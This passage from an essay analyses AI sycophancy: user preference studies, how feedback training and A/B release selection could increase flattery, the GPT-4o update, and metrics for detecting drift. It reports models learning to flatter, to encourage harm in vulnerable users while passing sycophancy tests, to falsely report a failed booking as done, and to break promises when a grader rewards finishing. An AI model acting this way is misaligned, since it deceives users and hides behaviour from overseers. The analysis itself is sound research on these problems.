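Batista and Griffiths prove a more general result about people who reason in this way. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what people knew at the start and d₁ the chatbot's example. If people guess each rule as often as they believe it, and the chatbot picks an example to fit each guess, then on average

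E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀).

The average belief in each rule does not change. Individuals become surer of their guesses, but the group gets no closer to the truth.

The experiment supports the claim about confidence better than the claim about discovery. Participants found the rule somewhat more often when the chatbot deliberately contradicted their guess than when it confirmed it (14.1 percent compared with 8.4 percent), but this difference could be due to chance. Compliments don't seem to have been the main problem. Another version had instructions to validate people's thinking and make them feel intelligent, but not to choose confirming examples. With that version, 11.8 percent found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot.

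Batista and Griffiths didn't ask which chatbot people would choose, but the drop-out figures may hint at their preferences. In the group that saw random sequences, 16.1 percent left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 percent in the group that saw confirming ones. The chatbot that helped people most was also the one they most often abandoned, though they may have left because the puzzle had become confusing rather than because they disliked being contradicted. Still, the figures record behaviour rather than stated intentions, which is the kind of evidence needed to support the claim about returning users.

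### At once, on reflection and after the consequences

Almost all of these preferences come from people who had just finished a conversation. But when Coelho and Hale surveyed people internationally about AI in general, respondents mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from it (cited in Naveed and Fain).

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports a similar contrast. When 228 people thought about a personal problem, they considered emotional support and recognition of their strengths much more important from someone close to them than from an AI model. They wanted practical advice about equally from both. But when another 391 people discussed their problems with a model, they rated the sycophantic version 0.54 standard deviations higher than the neutral one on emotional support and 0.73 higher on validation and recognition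 of strengths. They rated the two versions about the same on practical advice. People apparently don't go to an AI model mainly for praise, but they appreciate support when they get it.

It isn't obvious whether users' real preference is the one they state or the one their ratings suggest. Saying that they value truth is easy and sounds better than admitting that they like compliments. A rating at the end of a pleasant chat may reflect the person's mood. It would help to ask people about the same conversation again a day later, after they had reread it or talked to a friend.

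The same researchers ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people, including a group that didn't use AI. The other participants had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model. They consistently found the sycophantic model more helpful than the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, even though it remembered nothing between conversations.

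This didn't visibly improve retention. About 16 percent of people in the AI groups didn't complete all 12 sessions, with no significant difference between the models. A $10 bonus for finishing gave everyone a reason to stay, so retention might still differ among unpaid users.

In the trial, people who used the sycophantic model were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one, at 5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7. They still rated the model as more helpful, so they probably didn't blame it for this. Contrary to fears, they were no more likely to rate themselves above the average person. But Batista and Griffiths describe a study by Rathje and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic after brief conversations with a sycophantic model. This boost may be short-lived or depend on the subject of the conversation.

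A person's preference could also change once the advice has had consequences. Suppose a man decides not to apologise to a friend because an assistant took his side, and a month later the friend has stopped calling. He may conclude that the assistant gave him bad advice, or that the friend was as unreasonable as the assistant had implied. In the second case, losing the friend would make him trust the assistant more. None of these experiments followed people's quarrels long enough to show which reaction is more common.

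Consequences are easier to observe in other tasks. Researchers could show customer service staff the headphone complaints from Naveed and Fain's study and ask whether they would grant a refund. The people who wrote the complaints would learn the decision and then choose an assistant for their next email. If they preferred the sycophantic assistant before hearing the decision but not after a refusal, their first preference would be a poor guide to long-term use.

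The clearest rejection of a sycophantic assistant happened outside the laboratory. LaMontagne recalls in *AI Sycophancy* that before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update in 2025, users had noticed that the model would endorse even a risky business idea. Their complaints show that some people object to obvious sycophancy, but not how many, because people who were enjoying the new version had little reason to write about it. Some users also ask for less agreement before anything goes wrong, as a minority did in Skjuve and colleagues' survey.

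### Which tasks and which users

The evidence for the third premise is strongest in conversations about personal problems, especially quarrels. In these conversations, people care about having been right, nobody can look up the answer, and the assistant usually hears only one side. Even this evidence covers only what people choose or say after a conversation, not whether they keep using the assistant.

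The idea that users prefer flattery has less support for decisions that have a correct answer or cost money. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people were more likely to want a chatbot's help with complex or factual tasks than with simple or subjective ones, and less likely to want it with moral ones. In that experiment, at least, people most wanted help where agreement is least useful. Chatting with the ordinary chatbot also made their answers to factual tasks somewhat more accurate, so they had a good reason to value it apart from its friendliness.

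The experiments don't identify a type of person who likes agreement. Cheng and colleagues found no significant sign that age, gender, personality or experience with AI changed how much people preferred the agreeing model. In the three-week trial, the main effects were no larger among people with weaker social ties. Experience may still help people discount what a chatbot tells them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, talking to the ordinary chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, more so among people who used AI at least weekly.

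People who rely on AI for emotional support may respond differently. For *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) collected diaries, chat transcripts and interviews from 24 people who often did so. They concluded that positive, personalised language helped build trust and seemed to discourage people from remembering that they were talking to a machine. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the language caused the trust. But it suggests that a short experiment with ordinary volunteers could underestimate how much praise matters to people who have confided in an assistant for months.

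There is much less evidence about praise of the person. Cheng and colleagues tested approval of people's actions, Eder and colleagues tested shared opinions, and Batista and Griffiths mainly tested how a chatbot responds to guesses. The more sycophantic chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* agreed more and flattered more, so people's slight dislike of it could have been a reaction to either. The paper also cites an experiment by Sun and Wang in which agreement without flattery increased trust in AI.

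The distinction between agreement and praise matters for recaps and portraits because they contain few opinions or decisions to agree with. A woman who is glad to hear that she was right to cancel dinner with her sister may still cringe when the same assistant calls her a visionary.

LaMontagne describes an MIT experiment, still under way, that could help to separate the two. The researchers, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, distinguish numerical sycophancy, which moves a factual answer towards what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, which consists of flattery, reassurance and tone. They plan to vary both and examine how the effects depend on people's initial confidence and on whether they recognise the sycophancy. They suspect that a new employee who lacks confidence may benefit from encouragement, while an experienced manager may trust the assistant more without it.

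## How training and product tests could make an assistant more flattering

The fourth premise is that training and product decisions favour whatever raises use. Even if users like flattery, their preference will make assistants more flattering only if it affects how companies build them. This could happen if a company trains its model on users' ratings, releases whichever version keeps the most users, or builds more of the features people use most. Memory could also make a model more agreeable without anyone rewarding it for agreeing.

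### Training on what users reward

Companies can get ratings for preference training from paid raters or from users. A poet who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a comment about her own poem has pride at stake, while a paid rater who compares two comments on the same poem does not.

Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, was an early case of training on what users do. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a second model to predict whether a reply would engage the user. They labeled replies using records of past chats instead of paid raters, counting a reply as engaging if, for example, the user kept writing or didn't press the button for a different reply. The chatbot drafted four replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted engagement.

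They tested three versions of this system on new users, with a comparison group that used the same chatbot without it. The table shows how much each version changed conversation length and the share of users still active on day thirty.

| What the second model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
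| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a gain of 30 percent would mean that thirteen users in a hundred return instead of ten. Conversation length and retention were also different goals, since of the three versions, the one that made conversations longest brought back the fewest people.

Irvine and colleagues showed that a company can train for retention, but they didn't measure flattery, so their results don't show that flattery increases retention. One result is slight evidence against that idea. When the second model learned to predict four-star ratings, the highest available, conversations became only about 1 percent longer, which could be chance, but when it learned to avoid one-star replies, they became almost 9 percent longer. Users apparently cared more about avoiding bad replies than about getting delightful ones.

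Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when users reward replies that are bad for them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then retrained it on the results and repeated the process.

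Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who wanted approval for them. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree strongly with any opinion, however extreme. Other simulated users asked it to book tickets with a tool that always failed. They disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to claim the booking had gone through.

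The researchers then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The descriptions of these users hinted that they were gullible or dependent. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and to behave normally with almost everyone else, and its scores on standard tests of sycophancy barely changed. If real assistants learned to do the same, a few people could receive a great deal of flattery without the average level rising.

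Removing the worst conversations from the training data helped in some cases and backfired in others. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying about the ticket, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling.

Williams and colleagues used simulated users and designed the feedback so that harmful replies would sometimes get higher ratings. Their experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such ratings, not how often people give them. But the 2 percent figure makes this weakness less serious. In the IQ experiment by Mobius and colleagues, about 9 percent of students would have paid to avoid learning their results, so it is plausible that a few percent of users would reward unearned praise.

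### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's accounts of its GPT-4o update describe this process in a released product. The company uses reinforcement learning to make a model more likely to give answers that score well on a mix of reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

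Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a flattering answer one point less than a frank one, and users' ratings give it two points more. If the main signal makes up 80 percent of the total score, the flattering answer loses:

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

If the main signal's share falls to 60 percent, the flattering answer wins:

0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2

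Training that discouraged flattery now encourages it, although neither signal has changed what it rewards.

OpenAI's standard pre-release tests of the model's behaviour mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the results of the standard tests and the A/B test than to the testers' impressions, and released the model.

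OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In a longer account published in May, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early.

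The episode supports the part of the premise about decisions, because the users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts. It gives less support to the idea that flattery raises use, because OpenAI didn't publish how much the test group liked the update or whether its members came back more often. A short test would also miss people who enjoy a flattering assistant for a few days and then tire of it.

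### When a model learns what its grader likes

Reinforcement learning may teach a model a more general habit of doing whatever is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. This is hard to distinguish from doing what users or developers want, because the grader usually rewards that too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

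The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty and the leaders preferred a finished task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish without it.

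When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, the version from late in training broke its promise 87 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent when they described one that rewarded honesty. For the version from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version was already breaking its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, which means the documents about honesty had improved its behavior and the ones about finishing hadn't made it worse.

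Højmark and colleagues tested coding and honesty, and they limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. If the same thing happens in ordinary chat, where a grader may estimate what people like, more training could produce a model that looks for whatever pleases the rater, which in some cases would be praise.

The results also suggest that a company could reduce flattery by rewarding frank assessments, since the late version mostly kept its promises when it predicted that honesty would score well. But the model might then be frank only when it predicts that a grader will check. In that case, a good score on a flattery test would be weak evidence of how it talks to users.

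### Releasing whichever version keeps users

A company that keeps releasing the winners of A/B tests will select for whatever made them win, even though the tests don't train the model. OpenAI says its small tests before a release compare users' ratings, their choices between two answers, and usage patterns. Other developers have relied on use more directly. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) compares chat models by retention and, because retention may not capture what is of interest, by the average time visitors spend. Time spent is also a measure of use, and a person can spend an hour with a chatbot without being helped.

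A simple model shows how flattery could rise under this kind of selection. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose a company tests five variants of its assistant before each release. They differ in usefulness, u, and flattery, f, which are independent and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Users care mostly about usefulness but like flattery a little:

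retention = u + 0.3f

The company releases the variant with the highest retention. To see what happens to flattery, start with the spread of the retention scores, which have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.3²) = √1.09. Flattery's correlation with retention is then 0.3/√1.09, or about 0.29. The best of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected rise in flattery is

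0.3/√1.09 × 1.163 ≈ 0.33 standard deviations per release.

If each new set of variants starts from the previous release, flattery will rise by about 3.3 standard deviations over ten releases, and usefulness by about 11. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting the flattery or even knowing about it.

The drift would be hard to see from one release to the next. Because chance plays a large part in which variant wins, flattery would fall in roughly 37 percent of releases. After ten releases, there would be about a 14 percent chance that the assistant flattered people less than it did at the start.

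The outcome depends on what users like and on what the company measures, as the table shows.

| How the company picks the winner | Change in flattery | Change in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| By retention, and users like flattery (u + 0.3f) | +0.33 | +1.11 |
| By retention, and users dislike flattery (u − 0.3f) | −0.33 | +1.11 |
| By retention minus 0.3f, and users like flattery | 0 | +1.16 |
| The same, but the company can detect only half of the flattery | +0.17 | +1.14 |

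If users dislike flattery as much as they liked it in the first case, the same selection removes it. If they like it but the company subtracts 0.3f from each variant's score, selection depends only on usefulness and the drift stops. Expected retention then rises by 1.16 per release instead of 1.21, so the company gives up only about 4 percent of the gain.

The correction works only if the company measures flattery well. Random measurement errors would make the choice of variant less reliable but wouldn't bring back the drift, while missing a whole type of flattery would. In the last row of the table, flattery has two equally important and independent parts, such as open praise and leaving out a user's faults, and the company detects only the praise. Half of the drift then remains, all of it in the unmeasured part.

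The weight of 0.3 is the most doubtful number in the model. In the experiments on user preferences, people liked agreement better than disapproval but mostly didn't prefer a chatbot that was more sycophantic than an ordinary one. For today's assistants, the true weight may therefore be close to zero for many tasks, though it is probably higher for quarrels and other personal problems. It could also become negative as flattery increases, which would slow and then stop the drift.

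Choosing between finished versions also has a fairly weak effect on an assistant's behavior. Picking one variant out of five provides at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information per release, whereas preference training can draw on millions of ratings. A/B tests are therefore more likely to let through flattery that came from training, as happened with GPT-4o, than to create much of it.

Some informal evidence suggests that assistants have become more flattering over successive releases. In *The Age of AI Flattery*, Rozado simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user objected to a model's first answer. The share of next replies containing some flattery ranged from about 10 percent to over 50 percent, depending on the model. Newer models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to flatter more than GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Rozado suggests that training on user feedback may be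 responsible. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, and another AI model graded the replies, looking only for hints of flattery. The models tested are also well behind current ones.

### Memory and long conversations

Ratings and A/B tests can increase flattery only if users respond well to it, but memory could increase it however users respond. If a model becomes more agreeable whenever it knows something about the user, a company could make its assistant more flattering just by turning memory on.

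*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real conversations. Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot for everyday questions for two weeks, sending it an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with or without this history. Like Cheng and colleagues, they adapted the conflicts from Reddit posts whose writers the forum had blamed, so they counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong.

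Without any history, the rate of sycophantic answers ranged from 30 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 73 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Adding a short profile of the student, drawn from the conversations, raised the rate by 16 percentage points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then sided with the user in about three quarters of cases.

The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which may have caused part of the increase. When the same three models received the full conversations without that instruction, their rates rose by only 12, 2 and 4 points. A product that uses memory presumably needs some such instruction, and the wording of that instruction could matter more than what the assistant remembers.

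Long conversations can also make models more agreeable, even if they contain nothing about the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated text of the same length, made up of factual questions and writing tasks, the rate rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-4.1 Mini. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggests that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

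Personal context doesn't always make a model more agreeable. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either the profile or the full history, and Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the history but not with the profile. The researchers had to build their own profiles because they couldn't test the memory systems inside commercial products. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

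Jain and colleagues measured agreement rather than praise. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, came a little closer to praise by also looking at emotional alignment. They tested nine models and found that personalisation increased the models' emotional alignment with users. Its effect on whether the models kept an independent judgment depended on their role, such as adviser or debater.

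Memory could also increase flattery in the selection model even if users don't care about flattery. Suppose variants with better memory are both more useful and more flattering, so that u and f have a correlation of 0.3. A company that selects purely for usefulness will then raise flattery by 0.3 × 1.163, or about 0.35 standard deviations per release. That is slightly more than in the original example, and it doesn't require the third premise. If the more useful variants tended to be franker instead, selection for usefulness would reduce flattery.

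### What managers build, and what pays for it

Managers decide which features get built. A recap that people open and share is easy to justify, so the team will probably get to make another. A team that tracks sharing may also learn which results people like to post. Suppose it drafts forty archetypes for the first recap and keeps the twenty that users share most for the second. It will probably keep "Creative Debugger" and drop "Abandons Projects in March", even if the latter describes more people. The second recap will be more flattering than the first, although the managers were only trying to make it popular.

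This is a guess about how such teams work, and the companies haven't published the records that would confirm it.

Features can also increase flattery when the company is trying to reduce it. OpenAI responded to the GPT-4o episode partly by promising more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities. This lets users ask for more pushback, as some people in the survey by Skjuve and colleagues did, but it also lets users choose a personality that praises them, and the company can then fairly say that they chose it.

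How an assistant makes money partly determines what its managers count as success. ChatGPT had no advertising until 2026. In January, OpenAI announced a US test of ads for users on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, but not for those on the more expensive Plus and Pro plans or for businesses (Willison, 2026, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*). The ads started in February. By October, more than 100,000 advertisers were using them in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

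Advertising revenue reached an annualised rate of $1 billion by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The rate was $2 billion before the holidays and $3 billion by early December, after a jump on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026).

An ad-funded assistant generally earns more when people open it more often and stay longer, because it can show them more ads. A subscriber pays the same fee for ten messages as for a thousand, and the extra messages use more of the company's computing power. Ads, unlike subscriptions, therefore give managers a reason to care about minutes and visits.

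So far, though, OpenAI earns little from each person who sees ads. Ad revenue of $2 billion a year, spread over more than a billion weekly users, comes to less than two dollars per user. Leaving out people on ad-free plans would raise that figure, but a Go subscription brings in $96 a year before any ad revenue. Persuading one free user to subscribe is probably worth more to OpenAI than getting dozens to chat a little longer.

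### What holds flattery back

Business customers have the clearest reason to object to flattery. A firm that uses an assistant to check contracts or write code can lose money if the assistant praises bad work. OpenAI lists sales to businesses and developers among its main sources of income. If a company sells the same model to businesses and to the public, pressure from businesses may make it franker for everyone.

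That protection is limited, because a company can give its consumer product a warmer personality than the version it sells to businesses. Business customers also judge an assistant by their own tasks, so a firm that is happy with how a model reviews contracts won't notice how it talks to someone about her divorce.

Subscriptions discourage flattery if people pay for practical help. If someone subscribes for help with tax forms, compliments on her filing system give her little reason to renew, and she may cancel if the assistant's praise leads her to miss a mistake. But renewal is a form of retention, so if compliments persuade some people to keep paying, subscriptions also reward flattery, though they don't reward long chats.

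A company also has its reputation to protect. Users' objections helped end the GPT-4o update within days, after OpenAI's own tests had failed to stop it. Complaints work best against a sudden change, because people can compare this week's assistant with last week's. A gradual rise in flattery, like the one in the selection model, would be harder to notice, and new users would have no earlier version to compare it with.

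The labs' published rules could also counteract gradual changes, but only if somebody checks whether the model follows them. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but the release went ahead because none of the company's checks measured sycophancy. Its later promise to test for sycophancy and block releases over bad behaviour is therefore a stronger restraint than the rule alone. How well it works depends on whether the tests cover praise and omission as well as agreement.

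OpenAI has also made promises about engagement. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI says they are no longer optimizing ChatGPT to keep you chatting* reports that, before introducing ads, the company said it wanted people to use ChatGPT when it helps and not when it doesn't. OpenAI made a similar pledge when it announced the ads: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Ads are coming to ChatGPT*). Reece doubts that a company can earn money from ads for long without wanting to show more of them. A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) thought this pledge would be harder to keep than OpenAI's other promises about ads.

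In March, OpenAI reported that in the early results of its advertising test, the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and few people had dismissed the ads. Those results don't show whether ad revenue changes what the company rewards in its models.

The pledge is also narrow, because it covers time spent but not retention. OpenAI could keep the pledge and still release the version of ChatGPT that brings people back on the most days, even if they return partly because it compliments them.

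## Product metrics that would show the change

Companies already collect retention, session length and approving ratings, but these metrics are of little use for detecting a drift towards flattery. All three can rise when an assistant flatters people or when it helps them more. To tell the two apart, a company has to compare what the assistant writes about its users with an accurate assessment of them.

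### Why the usual numbers can't show it

A long session can mean that a user is enjoying compliments, working through a hard problem, or asking the same question again because the earlier answers were wrong. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the experience of 26 experts on product testing, reports that Bing once made its search results worse on purpose. People put more effort into rewording their searches but gradually lost confidence and came back less often. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a similar case, in which poor search results sharply increased the number of searches per user. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024), which tested recommendations on groups of 80,000 users, also concluded that longer sessions don't guarantee satisfaction.

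Retention is a better sign of value, since people tend to leave a product that doesn't help them. But it counts a user who returns for a working spreadsheet formula the same as one who returns for a compliment. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) also proves that a short A/B test can show higher retention from a change that will lower it in the long run.

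A more flattering update can raise retention at first but leave an assistant with fewer users in the long run. Suppose an assistant gains 100 devoted and 100 casual users every month, and 95 percent of devoted users and 50 percent of casual users stay each month. The totals settle at 2,000 devoted and 200 casual users, and 2,000 of these 2,200 people stay each month. A more flattering update then raises casual retention to 65 percent but lowers devoted retention to 94 percent. In the first month, 2,010 people stay, so the update looks like a small success. In the long run, the totals settle at about 1,670 devoted and 290 casual users, 11 percent fewer people than before.

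A rise in approving ratings is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the assistant agrees more with people who are right or more with people who are wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences between AI answers. In the one with the clearest pattern, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5 percent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 percent. In another, the two figures were almost equal. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right.

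Ratings may not rise steadily with flattery. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) compared replies with five levels of validation and found that trust rose and then fell as validation increased. A rather cold assistant and a gushing one could therefore get the same trust score.

### Counting unrequested remarks about the user

To detect more talk about users, a company can send the same set of prompts to every release and calculate

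share = unrequested sentences about the user / all sentences in the replies.

The prompts should ask for ordinary things, such as a recipe or help with code. They should run in accounts with the same invented memories, because an assistant with no information about a user can say little about that user. Suppose 200 prompts produce 2,000 sentences from each release. If the March release makes 40 unrequested remarks about the user, each one sentence long, and the September release makes 90, the share has risen from 2 to 4.5 percent.

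Coders need a rule for borderline sentences. They should count "You always think so carefully about food" but not "I left out the almonds because of your allergy", which mentions the user to explain the recipe. People can apply rules like this fairly consistently. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 1,909 sentences by the kind of praise they contained, if any, and their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

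*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* comes closest to a public measurement of drift, although it covers one-sided arguments and flattery rather than all remarks about the user. The researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. The paper reports no significant trend since 2024 in flattery or in the share of arguments that favour the user's leaning. This conflicts with Rozado's finding that newer models flatter more, perhaps because his simulated users objected to the model's first answer. The 102 models also had no information about the user's past, so assistants with memory could still be drifting.

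The researchers changed AI graders partway through because Claude Sonnet 4, which had graded the earlier models, was no longer available. If the new grader was more lenient, it could have hidden a rise. A company can check for this by having the new grader grade some of the old replies too.

Chance is another source of error. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, submitted the same prompts to four chat products three times. An AI grader gave all three replies the same label in only 76 percent of cases, so a company should average several runs before concluding that a release has changed.

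The prompts also lose their value if developers train the assistant on them or adjust it until it does well on them. It helps to keep some prompts secret and to replace a few at a time, as long as the old and new sets overlap enough to compare releases.

Even a perfect count would miss flattery by omission, because a recap that leaves out a user's abandoned projects has no extra sentence to count. The count would also include accurate criticisms and empty compliments equally, so it needs a second measure.

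### Changing the author's name

Naveed and Fain ran a form of the author-swap test on the four versions of their chatbot. They asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, sometimes adding that the user had or hadn't written the piece. GPT-4o then judged whether this made the feedback more positive. The table shows how often it did, excluding ties, so 50 percent would mean no effect. The last column is the difference between the other two.

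| Version of the chatbot | "I wrote" | "I did not write" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 64.4% | 48.0% | 16.4 |
| Ordinary | 79.5% | 45.6% | 33.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 81.1% | 39.1% | 42.0 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 80.8% | 37.6% | 43.2 |

Claiming authorship had about the same effect on the ordinary chatbot as on the two sycophantic ones. The gap between feedback on claimed and disowned work distinguishes them better, because the sycophantic chatbots were harsher about work the user disowned. Testers should therefore include a prompt that doesn't say who wrote the work, so they can tell whether a gap comes from kinder feedback on users' own work or harsher feedback on other people's.

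These percentages measure how often feedback became more positive, but not by how much. An assistant that was slightly warmer about every poem would score 100 percent, the same as one that called every user a genius. Asking the assistant for a mark out of ten shows the size of the change, but its written comments might become more flattering while its marks stay the same, so it makes sense to record both.

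Testers also have to keep other hints out of the submission. Including the phrase "I really like" about the piece made the ordinary chatbot's feedback more positive 94.7 percent of the time, a larger effect than that of claiming to have written it.

The test could also work for recaps. The tester would upload the same invented chat history twice, once as "my year" and once as "my colleague's year", and ask for a summary each time. If the assistant calls the user a "Creative Debugger" but says the colleague starts projects and drops them, the difference would suggest flattery, even without a correct summary for comparison. Nobody seems to have tried this, and the test could miss flattery if the assistant is tactful about the colleague too.

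### Comparing the assistant with other judges

An author-swap test misses an assistant that gives everybody's novel nine out of ten. To catch this, a company can have independent people mark the same work, without telling them who wrote it, and calculate

overrating = average of (assistant's mark − independent raters' mark).

Raters may disagree about how much praise good work deserves. Vennemeyer and colleagues asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, which replies contained excessive praise. The teachers' agreement with each other was 0.58, and their agreement with the researchers averaged 0.45. A company should therefore use several raters and keep the panel similar between releases, so that differences between raters aren't mistaken for changes in the assistant.

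An average can also hide flattery. In Vennemeyer and colleagues' tests, the top tenth of contributions deserved about 200 times as much praise as the bottom tenth, but GPT-5.4 gave them only about four times as much. It overpraised weak contributions and underpraised the best ones. If an assistant gives weak stories two points too many and strong stories two points too few, its average overrating can be zero even though it flatters the weak writers. The company should report the gap between given and deserved ratings separately for weak, middling and strong work.

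The company can avoid arguments about taste by comparing the assistant's predictions with known outcomes. If an assistant tells 100 people that their grant applications have a 60 percent chance on average, and 35 of them get the grant, it was 25 percentage points too optimistic. However, outcomes arrive slowly and luck affects them, so the company would need many cases. Encouragement can also change the result, since a person who expects to succeed may prepare better for the interview.

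To test a yearly recap, raters could read an invented user's chats and list the user's main successes and failures that year. They could then count how many of each the recap mentions, to see whether it leaves out more failures than successes. A sentence count or a score out of ten can't show this.

### Waiting for weeks or months

People can judge advice better after they have acted on it. A company could ask users to rate a conversation immediately and again six weeks later, then compare the results across versions of the product. If one version's average falls from 4.5 to 3.9 out of 5 while the other's falls only from 4.3 to 4.2, the first version probably pleased people in a way that didn't last.

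A lower score on the second survey may not be due to flattery, because a confident but mistaken answer about tax would lose points too. People who have stopped using the assistant are also less likely to answer the second survey, so the company should email them and compare response rates.

With a holdout group, the company keeps a random set of users on the old version for months and compares their behavior with everyone else's. This avoids relying on what people say. According to one survey that Sigerson and colleagues cite, most A/B tests in the industry last two weeks or less, so a holdout can reveal effects that take longer to appear.

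Facebook once turned off some of its feed's quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the holdout group.

Such reversals are rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But the experts agreed that reversals are more common when a change affects the quality of content. Flattery, like clickbait, may please people at first and disappoint them later, so a two-week result is less trustworthy for a flattering assistant than for a new menu.

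To run a holdout, an AI company has to pay to keep an old model running and deny some users a better one. The new version also changes during the test. After six months it may write better code and flatter users more, and either could cause a difference in retention. A third group that gets the new version without the flattering change would separate the two effects.

If users with the flattering version keep coming back for a year, the company learns from the holdout that the effect on use lasts, but not whether the assistant was accurate about them. The holdout also keeps the old version available, so the company can run the author-swap test on both versions with the same grader.

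### When the AI grader is wrong

People can't read millions of replies, so most of these measures depend on an AI model to grade them. Its errors can create a trend or hide one. Let π be the true share of replies with excessive praise, s the share of those that the grader catches, and f the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags. The share it reports is then

reported share = sπ + f(1 − π).

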